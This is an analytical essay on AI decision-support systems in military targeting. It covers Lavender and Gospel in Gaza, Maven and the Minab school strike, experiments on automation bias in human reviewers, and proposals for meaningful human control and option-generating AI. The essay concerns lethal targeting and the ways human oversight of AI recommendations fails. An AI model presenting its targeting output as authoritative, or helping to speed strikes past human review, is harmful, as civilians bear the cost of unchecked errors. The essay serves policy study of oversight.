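The best-known reports of this problem concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published investigations that relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. The investigations described two systems: Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommended buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants.

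The magazines' sources, as reported by Amoroso and colleagues, said that automation raised the number of targets nominated from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said that reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, sometimes marking people who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

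The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in April 2024. They said they did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that their directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial and the allegations conflict less than they seem to. In both, software supplies information about people, and analysts decide what to do with it. The IDF described what the rules required, while the sources described what they said staff did under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that without privileged access, it is difficult to identify what part a decision-support system played in any particular use of force.

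In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a later Washington Post investigation and judge that the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how confident its commanders needed to be in a nomination. If they are right, people at headquarters exercised control by choosing an acceptable level of error, not by judging each person on the list. Responsibility would then shift up the chain of command.

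Amoroso and colleagues call the Israeli use "alleged" but conclude that the reported practice breaches the duty to take precautions. They add that a force which knows of a 10 per cent error rate accepts the virtual certainty of hitting people it may not attack, and so also violates distinction and proportionality. This second conclusion is too quick, because any method of targeting, including one without computers, makes some mistakes virtually certain over thousands of strikes. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target, and whether Israeli reviewers did so depends largely on the 20-second claim, which is the most disputed of the allegations.

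### Maven and the war with Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff during the Iraq War. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, senior commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

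*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets were struck within a month. The pace fell from some 1,000 strikes on the first day to an average of roughly 400 targets a day after that. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was programmed to do, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, said that armed forces use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

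Feldstein's complaint about strategy also matters for control. People are supposed to set the aims in phase one of the targeting cycle, before anyone nominates a target. If commanders come to measure success by the number of strikes, the software's capacity starts to influence the aims it was meant to serve, and an officer who reviews nominations one at a time cannot correct that.

Supporters of Maven say that it makes targeting more accurate and spares civilians. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence for either claim. A rise in deaths after a system is introduced does not show that the system caused it, since the number of strikes and the kinds of places attacked may also have changed. But the armed forces hold the strike records that could settle the question, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide evidence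 before others accept that the software protects civilians.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

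Most of what is public about the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation that other outlets have summarised. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. Erfan (2026) relays these findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes well beyond them, since overreliance on AI is one of four causes listed. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to the intelligence record, which nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

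David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, and AI's exact role was unresolved. Petraeus may well be right, but a human's final decision is weak evidence of human control. If the file's description of the site was out of date, an officer could have studied it for half an hour and only become more confident in the mistake. To catch the error, the officer would have needed a recent picture of the site or a colleague whose job was to look for civilians.

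The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts relied on outdated maps. Maven therefore made a difference in Minab only if its speed removed a step at which somebody would have noticed the school. Erfan's account suggests it may have, since the system did work that used to take analysts hours, but only the full inquiry could confirm this.

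*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a Tomahawk flies to a target that someone has given it. If a person approved this target, the limits on autonomous weapons that states drafted in Geneva would not have applied to the strike.

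After a deadly strike on a school in Iran, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work if the second system compares new images with old records, but if both systems draw on the same old record, their agreement provides almost no further evidence that the record is correct.

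### What people do when the machine is wrong

Reports from wars rarely reveal what a reviewer saw or thought. Experiments do, but most of their participants are not soldiers. Researchers divide automation bias into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, and omission errors, in which a person misses what the machine did not report.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and responded when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

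Across a hundred events, the aid failed to report six. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. (The NASA report at one point gives the aided group's detection rate as 65 per cent, but its own average works out at 59.) The aid also gave six false prompts, which the instruments on the same screen contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, or 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

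The students with the aid guessed on average that it was about 82 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94. They responded correctly to more events than the students without it, about 89 against 84, but they also made a kind of mistake that hardly occurred without the aid. A person who cares only about the total number of mistakes would keep the aid. The result is less reassuring about control, because the human check failed most often in the few cases that needed it.

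In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with every prompt, and telling people that they must verify made no difference to either kind of error. Only training that explained automation bias helped. It reduced the average number of false prompts followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Requiring another signature after a bad strike would therefore probably do little to prevent the next one.

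Professionals also defer to machines. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated engine problem to study how checklists affect decisions in the cockpit. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) appears to report results from this experiment, though it does not name it. A quarter of the crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with three quarters of the crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft for them. In another simulation in the same article, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they wrote afterwards that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

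Making people accountable has less effect than one might hope. Mosier, Skitka and Heers held some airline-style crews explicitly accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel accountable as well as to check carefully and avoid errors. Some pilots also "remembered" supporting signs that had never appeared. An officer who is asked why a strike looked right may also recall evidence that was never there.

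Experience makes people less likely to follow a machine's wrong recommendation, but it does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 among very experienced ones. These figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, still less to targeting, because the product was fictitious and its suggestions were often wrong. But even very experienced radiologists were often misled with the original image in front of them.

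AI recommendations can also improve people's decisions. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* summarises a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. A supporter of Maven could fairly hope for a similar result, though it might be harder to confirm. An army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed, whereas the clinicians' answers could be compared with a known diagnosis.

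Explaining the machine's reasoning is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's advice on manoeuvres 75 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, so they did not follow it blindly. Making the aid more transparent had no significant effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. The experiment was small, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

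Even less is known about large language models, which some targeting systems now include. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. A language model could summarise the file on the truck in a confident paragraph, which an officer might find harder to doubt than a bare score.

### Cadets, civilians and airplanes

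Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds per image. After answering, most received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst and was randomly right or wrong. They could then change their answer.

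People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after advice from the AI. Their estimated switching rate was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among those with the least background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that slight knowledge makes people overconfident. However, the switching rate includes people who rightly corrected an error, so it measures reliance on the AI rather than bias itself.

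Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

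This is the best evidence that soldiers may do better than Skitka's students. Cadets also relied on the aid more sensibly, switching nearly twice as often when they heard it had been extensively tested. The researchers suggest that training explains the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The civilians also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

The experiment made independent judgment easier than most targeting systems do. Every cadet had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven or Lavender starts from the target the system nominates. No cadet faced a queue of hundreds of recommendations, a superior who counted approvals, or an aid that had been right all month. That last condition matters because, as Kahn and colleagues note, earlier research found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than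 with aids whose accuracy varies. The experiment also could not detect omission errors. Perhaps most importantly, Kahn and colleagues accept that an army could cause the same harm by instructing its staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than it deserves, however well calibrated each officer is.

They also found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. By their measure, it occurred in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups, far more often than automation bias. But they counted every failure to switch after correct advice, and they concede that this measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

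### The USS Vincennes

Both biases appear in arguments about the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar and other data to track aircraft and help the crew decide whether to fire.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own wrong judgment. The political scientist P. W. Singer takes the opposite view, that the crew deferred to a computer nobody was willing to challenge.

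The US Navy's investigation mostly supports the first reading. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. But "identified" slightly overstates what Aegis did, which was to display data from which the crew could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner. The system may also have added to the confusion by changing the aircraft's track number and giving the old number to another aircraft that was descending.

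The downing of Flight 655 is therefore weak evidence for automation bias and only fairly good evidence for aversion to automation. It shows more clearly that people who expect an attack can misread accurate information. Software that firmly labelled the plane an airliner might have saved it, but a firm label of "fighter" would have confirmed what the crew already believed.

### Twenty seconds or thirty minutes

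A hypothetical example illustrates how much time a serious review would take. Software nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewers catch 59 per cent of the wrong ones if they spend 20 seconds on each target, and 97 per cent if they spend 30 minutes. These percentages are the shares that Skitka's students caught with and without an aid.

| Time per nomination | Total reviewer time | Errors left if reviewers catch 59% | Errors left if reviewers catch 97% |
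|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | 50 hours | 4.1 | 0.3 |

Both catch rates appear in both rows because Skitka compared people with and without an aid, not short reviews with long ones. The experiment doesn't show that a half-hour review would catch 97 per cent of errors. If it did, the longer review would take almost 49 and a half more hours and prevent 3.8 wrong strikes, which is about 13 hours of work for each strike prevented. Seven people on eight-hour shifts could do the longer review in a day. For 1,000 nominations a day, a force would need about 63 people. Employing them would cost little compared with a thousand strikes, so a shortage of reviewers is usually the commanders' choice.

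Giving reviewers more time has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Reviewers who look harder may also reject sound nominations, and some targets will leave before the review is finished. More time also helps only if the file contains evidence that could expose a mistake. In Minab, that evidence was apparently missing, so the catch rate might have been close to zero however long reviewers took. Reviewers can also study evidence against a nomination for a long time and still discount it.

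If better software made only 1 wrong nomination in 100, reviewers might grow so used to good ones that they caught just 20 per cent of the bad. They would miss 0.8 errors per 100 nominations on average, far fewer than the 4.1 above. Civilians would be safer, but the reviewers would contribute almost nothing to their safety. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for requiring a human to approve the strike.

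### Extending meaningful human control to advice

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini want the requirement of meaningful human control to cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. They build on Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier view that people should act as a fail-safe, and argue that someone who lacks the time or information to detect a failure only appears to be in control.

Their "extended" standard requires that people be in a position to do four things:

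- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true
- form considered, well-informed judgments about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter the system's information and advice.

The officer with the red box could do none of these in fifteen seconds. To make them possible, Amoroso and colleagues propose designing systems around human limits, for instance by slowing the process down before a high-stakes decision. (A more radical design would have the software always offer several options instead of a single recommendation.) They also want armed forces to define who is responsible for what along the chain of command, and to train users in "reflective skepticism" as well as in how to operate the system. Ideally a treaty would contain these measures. Failing that, states could write them into their own military manuals.

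This standard is clearly better than asking whether a human is in the loop, but the words "in a position to" are too weak. Skitka's students were in a position to assess every prompt, and they still followed most of the false ones. A force could therefore formally meet much of the standard while its reviewers let most errors through. It would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, by planting errors deliberately or using a similar method.

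The experiments also support some of the three measures better than others. Training has the best evidence, from Skitka's second experiment and perhaps from West Point. States have already accepted the general idea. By October 2024, nearly 60 had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training against automation bias, and a May 2025 version of the Geneva text included measures to detect and reduce it. Defining responsibilities will help investigators after a bad strike, but the study of accountable pilots gives little reason to think it makes people check the machine's recommendations. Slowing decisions down will be the least popular measure with armed forces, because they buy the software mainly for speed.

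### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to judge

A reasonable argument for speed is that if software finds and documents targets in minutes, the staff who used to spend days on this can spend that time on judgment. On this view, Maven could give a legal adviser an afternoon to consider a strike on a farmhouse, rather than the ten minutes available before.

Whether this happens depends on how many targets a force then tries to process. If a team has H working hours, prepares n nominations and spends a hours preparing each, the time left to review each one is

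t = H/n − a.

For example, a team with 60 hours that prepares 100 nominations at 30 minutes each has 6 minutes left to review each one. If software cuts preparation to almost nothing, the team can spend almost 36 minutes on each review, and the defenders of speed are right. The team could even handle 600 nominations and still review each for about 6 minutes. At 10,000 nominations, however, it would have less than 22 seconds for each. The increase that +972's sources described, from 50 a year to 100 a day, is 730-fold. With the same staff, the total time for preparing and reviewing each target would fall to one 730th of what it was.

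Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time, because it comes from superiors who expect people to match the machine's pace. They distinguish it from inherent scarcity, as when a nuclear missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. In that case, an AI warning system might give leaders longer to decide by detecting a launch sooner. But even a very accurate system will occasionally report an attack that is not happening, and software can make mistakes that no human observer would. Given the stakes, somebody has to verify the warning, and if engineers cannot easily explain how the system reached it, verification may use up the time the system saved.

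That reply is less decisive than it looks, because officers also have to verify warnings from ordinary radars and satellites. Only the extra checking that AI makes necessary matters here, and it could be small for a system that just adds an independent signal. If leaders treated the system's warning as a reason to skip the other checks, they would gain time but run a terrible risk.

In conventional targeting the shortage is easier to fix, because commanders control the number of nominations. They could set a maximum per reviewer and shift, and raise it only when they add reviewers or when tests with seeded errors show that reviewers still catch them. An inspector could check compliance from the system's logs. The limit would prevent the force from striking some targets, and commanders would be under the greatest pressure to lift it in the first hours of a war, when they most want a high rate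 of strikes.

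## The proposal that AI should only generate options

A cap on nominations gives reviewers more time, but the software still gives them one answer to accept or refuse. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, French and Lindsay (2022) propose limiting AI to an option generator, a decision-support system that offers several courses of action and never a single recommendation. Their proposal concerns software that advises, whereas discussion of military AI usually centres on lethal autonomous weapons, as French notes in *War and Technology*.

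### Four concerns about letting AI decide

French and Lindsay reply to two arguments for handing decisions to machines. The roboticist Ron Arkin argues that fear and rage lead soldiers to break the laws of war, and that robots could do better. Others argue that the side that decides faster wins, an idea they take from John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). French and Lindsay answer that Boyd's model suits air combat better than urban combat, where people at many levels of command decide at once and a quick bad decision can be worse than a late one.

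Their first concern is automation bias. They rely on the flight-simulator experiments and on the USS Vincennes, although the US Navy's investigation gives little support to their claim that the crew deferred to its computer. They add that software can repeat its makers' prejudices while looking objective. In 2016 an algorithm that judged an international beauty contest favoured lighter-skinned contestants, mainly because its training photographs included too few people with darker skin. IBM's Watson for Oncology reportedly suggested treating a cancer patient who already seemed to be bleeding severely with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. These cases show that AI advice can be bad, but not that people follow it, and in Watson's case doctors objected.

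The second concern is ethical deskilling, the loss of skill in moral judgment through lack of practice.

The third argument is strategic. In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, called for rapid adoption of AI across the department. French and Lindsay reply that being first with a weapon has had mixed results. The longbow helped the English at Agincourt, but the first submarine failed in the American Revolution, and Germany lost the Second World War despite flying the first jet fighters. They also think an enemy could predict or hack software more easily than it could turn human troops against their own side. The history is a good reason not to rush but a weaker reason to keep AI from deciding, because an army could adopt AI slowly and still let it decide. The hacking risk also applies to AI that only generates options.

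The fourth is responsibility. If a system offers troops one target and innocent people die, investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or a technician, and perhaps nobody would answer for it. French and Lindsay see no benefit in making robots legally responsible, since punishing one would not make anybody safer. If AI never decides, the people in charge remain culpable and have a reason to watch it closely. However, making them culpable does not give them the time or information they would need for the blame to be fair.

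### Practice in moral judgment

The idea of moral deskilling comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Her paper *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. Besides good intentions, a soldier needs the judgement to see what compassion or restraint requires in a particular situation. Soldiers develop this judgement by making decisions about force, getting some of them wrong and hearing from people with better judgement.

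Supervising a machine gives them much less practice. Vallor points out that the operators of some weapons have only a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and that one person may have to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones. A supervisor needs experience of making the same kind of decision to overrule a machine well, and nobody gets that experience once machines make nearly all such decisions. Vallor doubts that simulators carry enough moral weight to replace it.

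Vallor thinks the loss would matter even if machines made better decisions. Soldiers who share a professional ethic have a reason to show restraint towards one another, and civilians find it easier to welcome them home. French and Lindsay add that people keep their good habits after leaving the forces, so an army that stops soldiers practising them takes away something valuable.

They also compare weighing up strikes to celestial navigation, which the US Naval Academy stopped teaching when ships came to rely on GPS, and later restored. Officers needed a backup and a way to notice when the electronics were wrong. An officer who regularly weighs up strikes may likewise notice when software is drifting towards an unlawful one. The comparison is limited, because officers have nothing as reliable as the stars to check a moral judgment against.

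Neither Vallor nor French and Lindsay measured whether soldiers who work with automated systems judge worse than others. Vallor accepts that this is an empirical question and that the answer depends on how people use the technology. Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology could also improve people's moral skills. Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that soldiers' virtues still matter in remote war. But a pilot who watches a target and decides whether to attack it gets much more practice at making judgments than an officer who approves a hundred nominations in a shift.

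Vallor's 2013 paper ends by suggesting that AI could show soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their decisions fit norms of honour and restraint. The option generator develops the first idea.

### From the concerns to the design rules

The four concerns are reasons not to let AI decide, but an army could address them by keeping AI out of command posts altogether. French and Lindsay therefore also need the premise that AI can help people under stress. People in combat may fixate on one part of a situation, believe they have only two choices when they have more, or freeze when they receive too much information. Software can process a lot of data quickly, so it could point out other courses of action and flag weak assumptions. French and Lindsay conclude that using AI only to generate options would give armed forces this benefit without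 raising the four concerns.

Their chapter implies five design rules:

1. The system never offers only one course of action.
2. It reports facts without implying what anyone should do about them.
3. It reminds users of the rules of engagement.
4. It gives the pros and cons of each option when time permits.
5. It leaves the interpretation of the law to people.

French and Lindsay insist that the AI offer several options and that people interpret the law. They want people to interpret the law partly because a lawful act may still be wrong, and a soldier who senses this must be free to refuse. They describe the rest of their proposal only as things a system could do.

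They forbid a lone option because it "becomes the voice of authority". They do not spell out the psychology, but their reasoning is probably that an officer who sees one recommendation can reject it only by contradicting a system that seems to know more, and without a worked-out alternative. If the system offers four options and endorses none, the officer can choose one without contradicting it. The officer also has to compare the options and find reasons to prefer one. This should weaken automation bias, give the officer some practice in judgment and make it clear who decided.

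French and Lindsay argue that AI should only generate options, but they did not build or test an option generator. Participants in the automation-bias experiments they cite did not choose among several options, so those experiments don't show whether people would do so well.

### The same truck on two screens

Suppose a drone is filming a covered truck beside a farmhouse at 14:10, and an officer must decide what to do. A system that makes recommendations might show this:

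> Target 0417: rocket truck, 91%.
> Strike now with one guided bomb.
> Expected civilian deaths: 0 to 3.
> Approve / Reject

An option generator with the same data might show this:

Suppose a military AI system reports that vehicle 0417 is a covered truck 15 metres from a farmhouse. The truck's shape is a 91% match with known rocket trucks, but its cargo has not been seen. People loaded furniture into it at 13:05. Three people entered the house at 13:40, and nobody has left. In a call intercepted at 08:00, a speaker said that rockets were due in the district that day but did not name a vehicle. The rules of engagement require confirmation that the target is military before firing.

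| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | Destroys any rockets before the enemy can fire them | Cargo unknown; up to three people in the house may die |
| Send a second drone (12 minutes) | May show the cargo | Truck may leave first |
| Follow the truck and decide on the open road | Away from the house | Drone may lose it; the family may be aboard |
| Leave the truck alone | No risk to the family | Any rockets aboard remain usable |

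The first screen also gives the officer a choice, because it has a "Reject" button. The rule against a lone option must therefore require more than a way to refuse. The second screen shows other options besides an immediate strike, with their likely consequences, so an officer who is uneasy about the strike can choose an alternative.

However, the second screen is better in two ways. It offers more options, and it shows that nobody has seen the cargo and that people were loading furniture an hour ago. An engineer could add those facts to the first screen and keep its single recommendation. If officers then refused the strike just as often as with the second screen, the list of options would have made no difference. A fair trial would need four screens, with one recommendation or several options, each with and without the extra facts.

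The second screen also has about 130 words, which take roughly half a minute to read, so an officer with fifteen seconds could not finish it. French and Lindsay allow for this by asking for pros and cons only when time permits, but that gives the least help to officers who are most rushed.

On Sharkey's five-level scale, the first screen is at L3. French and Lindsay do not use the scale, but their proposal is closest to L2, where a program suggests several targets and a person chooses. The second screen does not quite meet L2, because all four options concern a single truck that the software picked out. To meet L2, it would have to include other vehicles. Software that only displayed facts and the rules would be at L1.

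### One minute in Haditha

French and Lindsay's main example is the killing of 24 unarmed civilians by US Marines in Haditha, Iraq, on 19 November 2005. They draw on work that Mitt Regan and Kevin Mullaney later published as *One Minute in Haditha* (2019). Regan described the first shootings in a recorded lecture (University of Oxford, 2019). A roadside bomb killed a marine in a convoy led by Sergeant Frank Wuterich. About thirty seconds later, Wuterich saw five unarmed men standing by a white car some ten metres away. Another marine shouted at them in broken Arabic to get down, and Wuterich said afterwards that they had started to run. Less than a minute after the explosion, Wuterich opened fire and killed all five. They were four students and the driver they had hired to take them to class.

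According to French and Lindsay, the marines failed to notice that the car was riding too high to be full of weapons or explosives. French and Lindsay imagine a system that scans the scene and reports that the car appears to be civilian and has no heavy load. It might then calmly remind the marines that the men are probably civilians, that the rules of engagement prohibit firing unless fired upon, and that it has detected no incoming rounds.

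The imagined reminder does not match the rules Regan quotes, which allowed marines to fire if they were reasonably certain of a legitimate target, including anyone who showed hostile intent. An accurate reminder would have left Wuterich to judge whether men who ran away were hostile, and he had already decided they were. Some marines also reported small-arms fire after the explosion, so the system would have had to be right about the incoming rounds while contradicting people nearby. By calling the men likely civilians and stating that the rules forbid firing, the system would also have done some of the legal interpretation that French and Lindsay reserve for people.

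Wuterich had also been briefed on the rules. Regan tentatively suggests that Wuterich's fear and anger were not balanced by a strong enough aversion to killing innocent people, and that a stronger aversion might have slowed him down for a few vital seconds. A reminder would not create that aversion, though an unexpected voice might cause the same delay.

Reporting facts looks more promising. Regan mentions that the car was at the side of the road because somebody in the convoy had waved it over. A system that had recorded this could have given Wuterich an innocent explanation for what looked like an ambush. It would have had less than thirty seconds to do so, from when Wuterich saw the men to the first shot.

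### Milgram's rebellious peers

French and Lindsay also rely on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers went up to 450 volts, according to Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*. French and Lindsay write that a peer or a second authority could break the experimenter's hold just by asking questions, such as whether they should be doing this. They suggest that an AI adviser could have the same effect without giving contrary orders.

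In the version that Milgram describes in *The Perils of Obedience*, the peers did much more than ask questions. Two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, and 36 of the 40 real volunteers joined them. The other 4 went to the maximum, compared with 25 in the standard version, a very large difference even for such small groups. In another version, two experimenters of equal status gave opposite orders, and nobody gave a shock beyond the point where the experimenters disagreed.

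In both cases somebody took a side, which an option generator is not supposed to do. A neutral generator has less influence than the peers whose example is meant to justify it, and one that outputs "stop" is recommending a single course of action. French and Lindsay could make an exception for advice to hold fire, because an army can usually strike later but cannot undo a strike. This would be sensible, though soldiers could die if the system wrongly advised holding fire during a real attack.

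Milgram's volunteers were civilians, and soldiers may respond differently. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that, of 53 officer cadets, 62 per cent refused harmful orders in at least a tenth of trials in one run and 66 per cent did so in the other. The figures for civilians were 75 and 71 per cent. Haditha is also a poor match for Milgram's laboratory because Wuterich was in charge and nobody had ordered the shooting.

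It is even less clear that software can act as a peer. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Whether a person or an AI had written it, advice to lie made people less honest, while advice to be honest had no effect. This is discouraging for what French and Lindsay call an "artificial conscience", although lying for a few pounds is very different from shooting at people, and the AI's advice came from a language model that is now very old.

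More recent work is more favorable to the idea. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot told to shift people's ratings of immoral acts, partly through questions and comparisons and without judging the people, produced lasting changes. Questions from software can therefore influence people, as French and Lindsay hope, but a system is not neutral just because it only asks questions. People may also accept a machine in this role more readily than as a judge. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found a stronger preference for AI when the task was to check compliance with moral standards than when it was to make moral decisions. Participants who considered compliance were more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives.

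### What AI can do now

In 2022, French and Lindsay claimed that AI did well in games with fixed rules, such as chess and Go. But they thought talented human strategists would prevail in the real world until AI became as flexible as the human mind, perhaps through quantum computing.

In a US Air Force experiment, AI outperformed people at generating options, the task this proposal would give it. The experiment was the third in a series called DASH, which tests software that plans air operations. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard. The series is continuing, and the latest exercise included a joint Air Force and Space Force crew, according to Edwards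 (2026) in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

These results make it much more plausible that AI can generate good options. They also weaken French and Lindsay's strategic argument, because an army that insists on human planning may now be the one giving up an advantage. Their other three concerns do not depend on AI being a poor planner. A plan can also be viable without being lawful. The software considered risk, fuel, timing and routes, but a commander could not judge from those factors whether the harm to a family in a farmhouse was excessive.

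French and Lindsay want alternatives that make a commander stop and compare, but armed forces also want options that help them act quickly. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool promoted for its speed. After the second DASH experiment, the officer in charge of the programme said that so many options would let commanders carry out several "kill chains" (sequences from finding a target to striking it) at the same time. A commander who can act on every option does not have to weigh one against another.

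In that experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could compare in the time. They have to be reduced to a handful, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes decision-support systems that already evaluate and rank courses of action as well as generating them. French and Lindsay do not mention ranking in their rules, but ranking an option first is very close to recommending it.

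## Whether choosing from a machine's list preserves human judgment

Whoever cuts 300 plans to a handful makes a large part of the decision. The option generator's four suggestions for the truck beside the farmhouse satisfy French and Lindsay's rule against offering a single option, but they do not include telephoning the farmhouse to warn the family. Calling may well be a bad idea, since it might also warn a rocket crew, but the officer never gets to consider it.

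### What the list leaves out

People are poor at noticing gaps in a list that looks complete. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a version without several major causes. They should have raised the "other" category to about 47 per cent, but they raised it only to 14, which accounted for roughly a sixth of what was missing. Car mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

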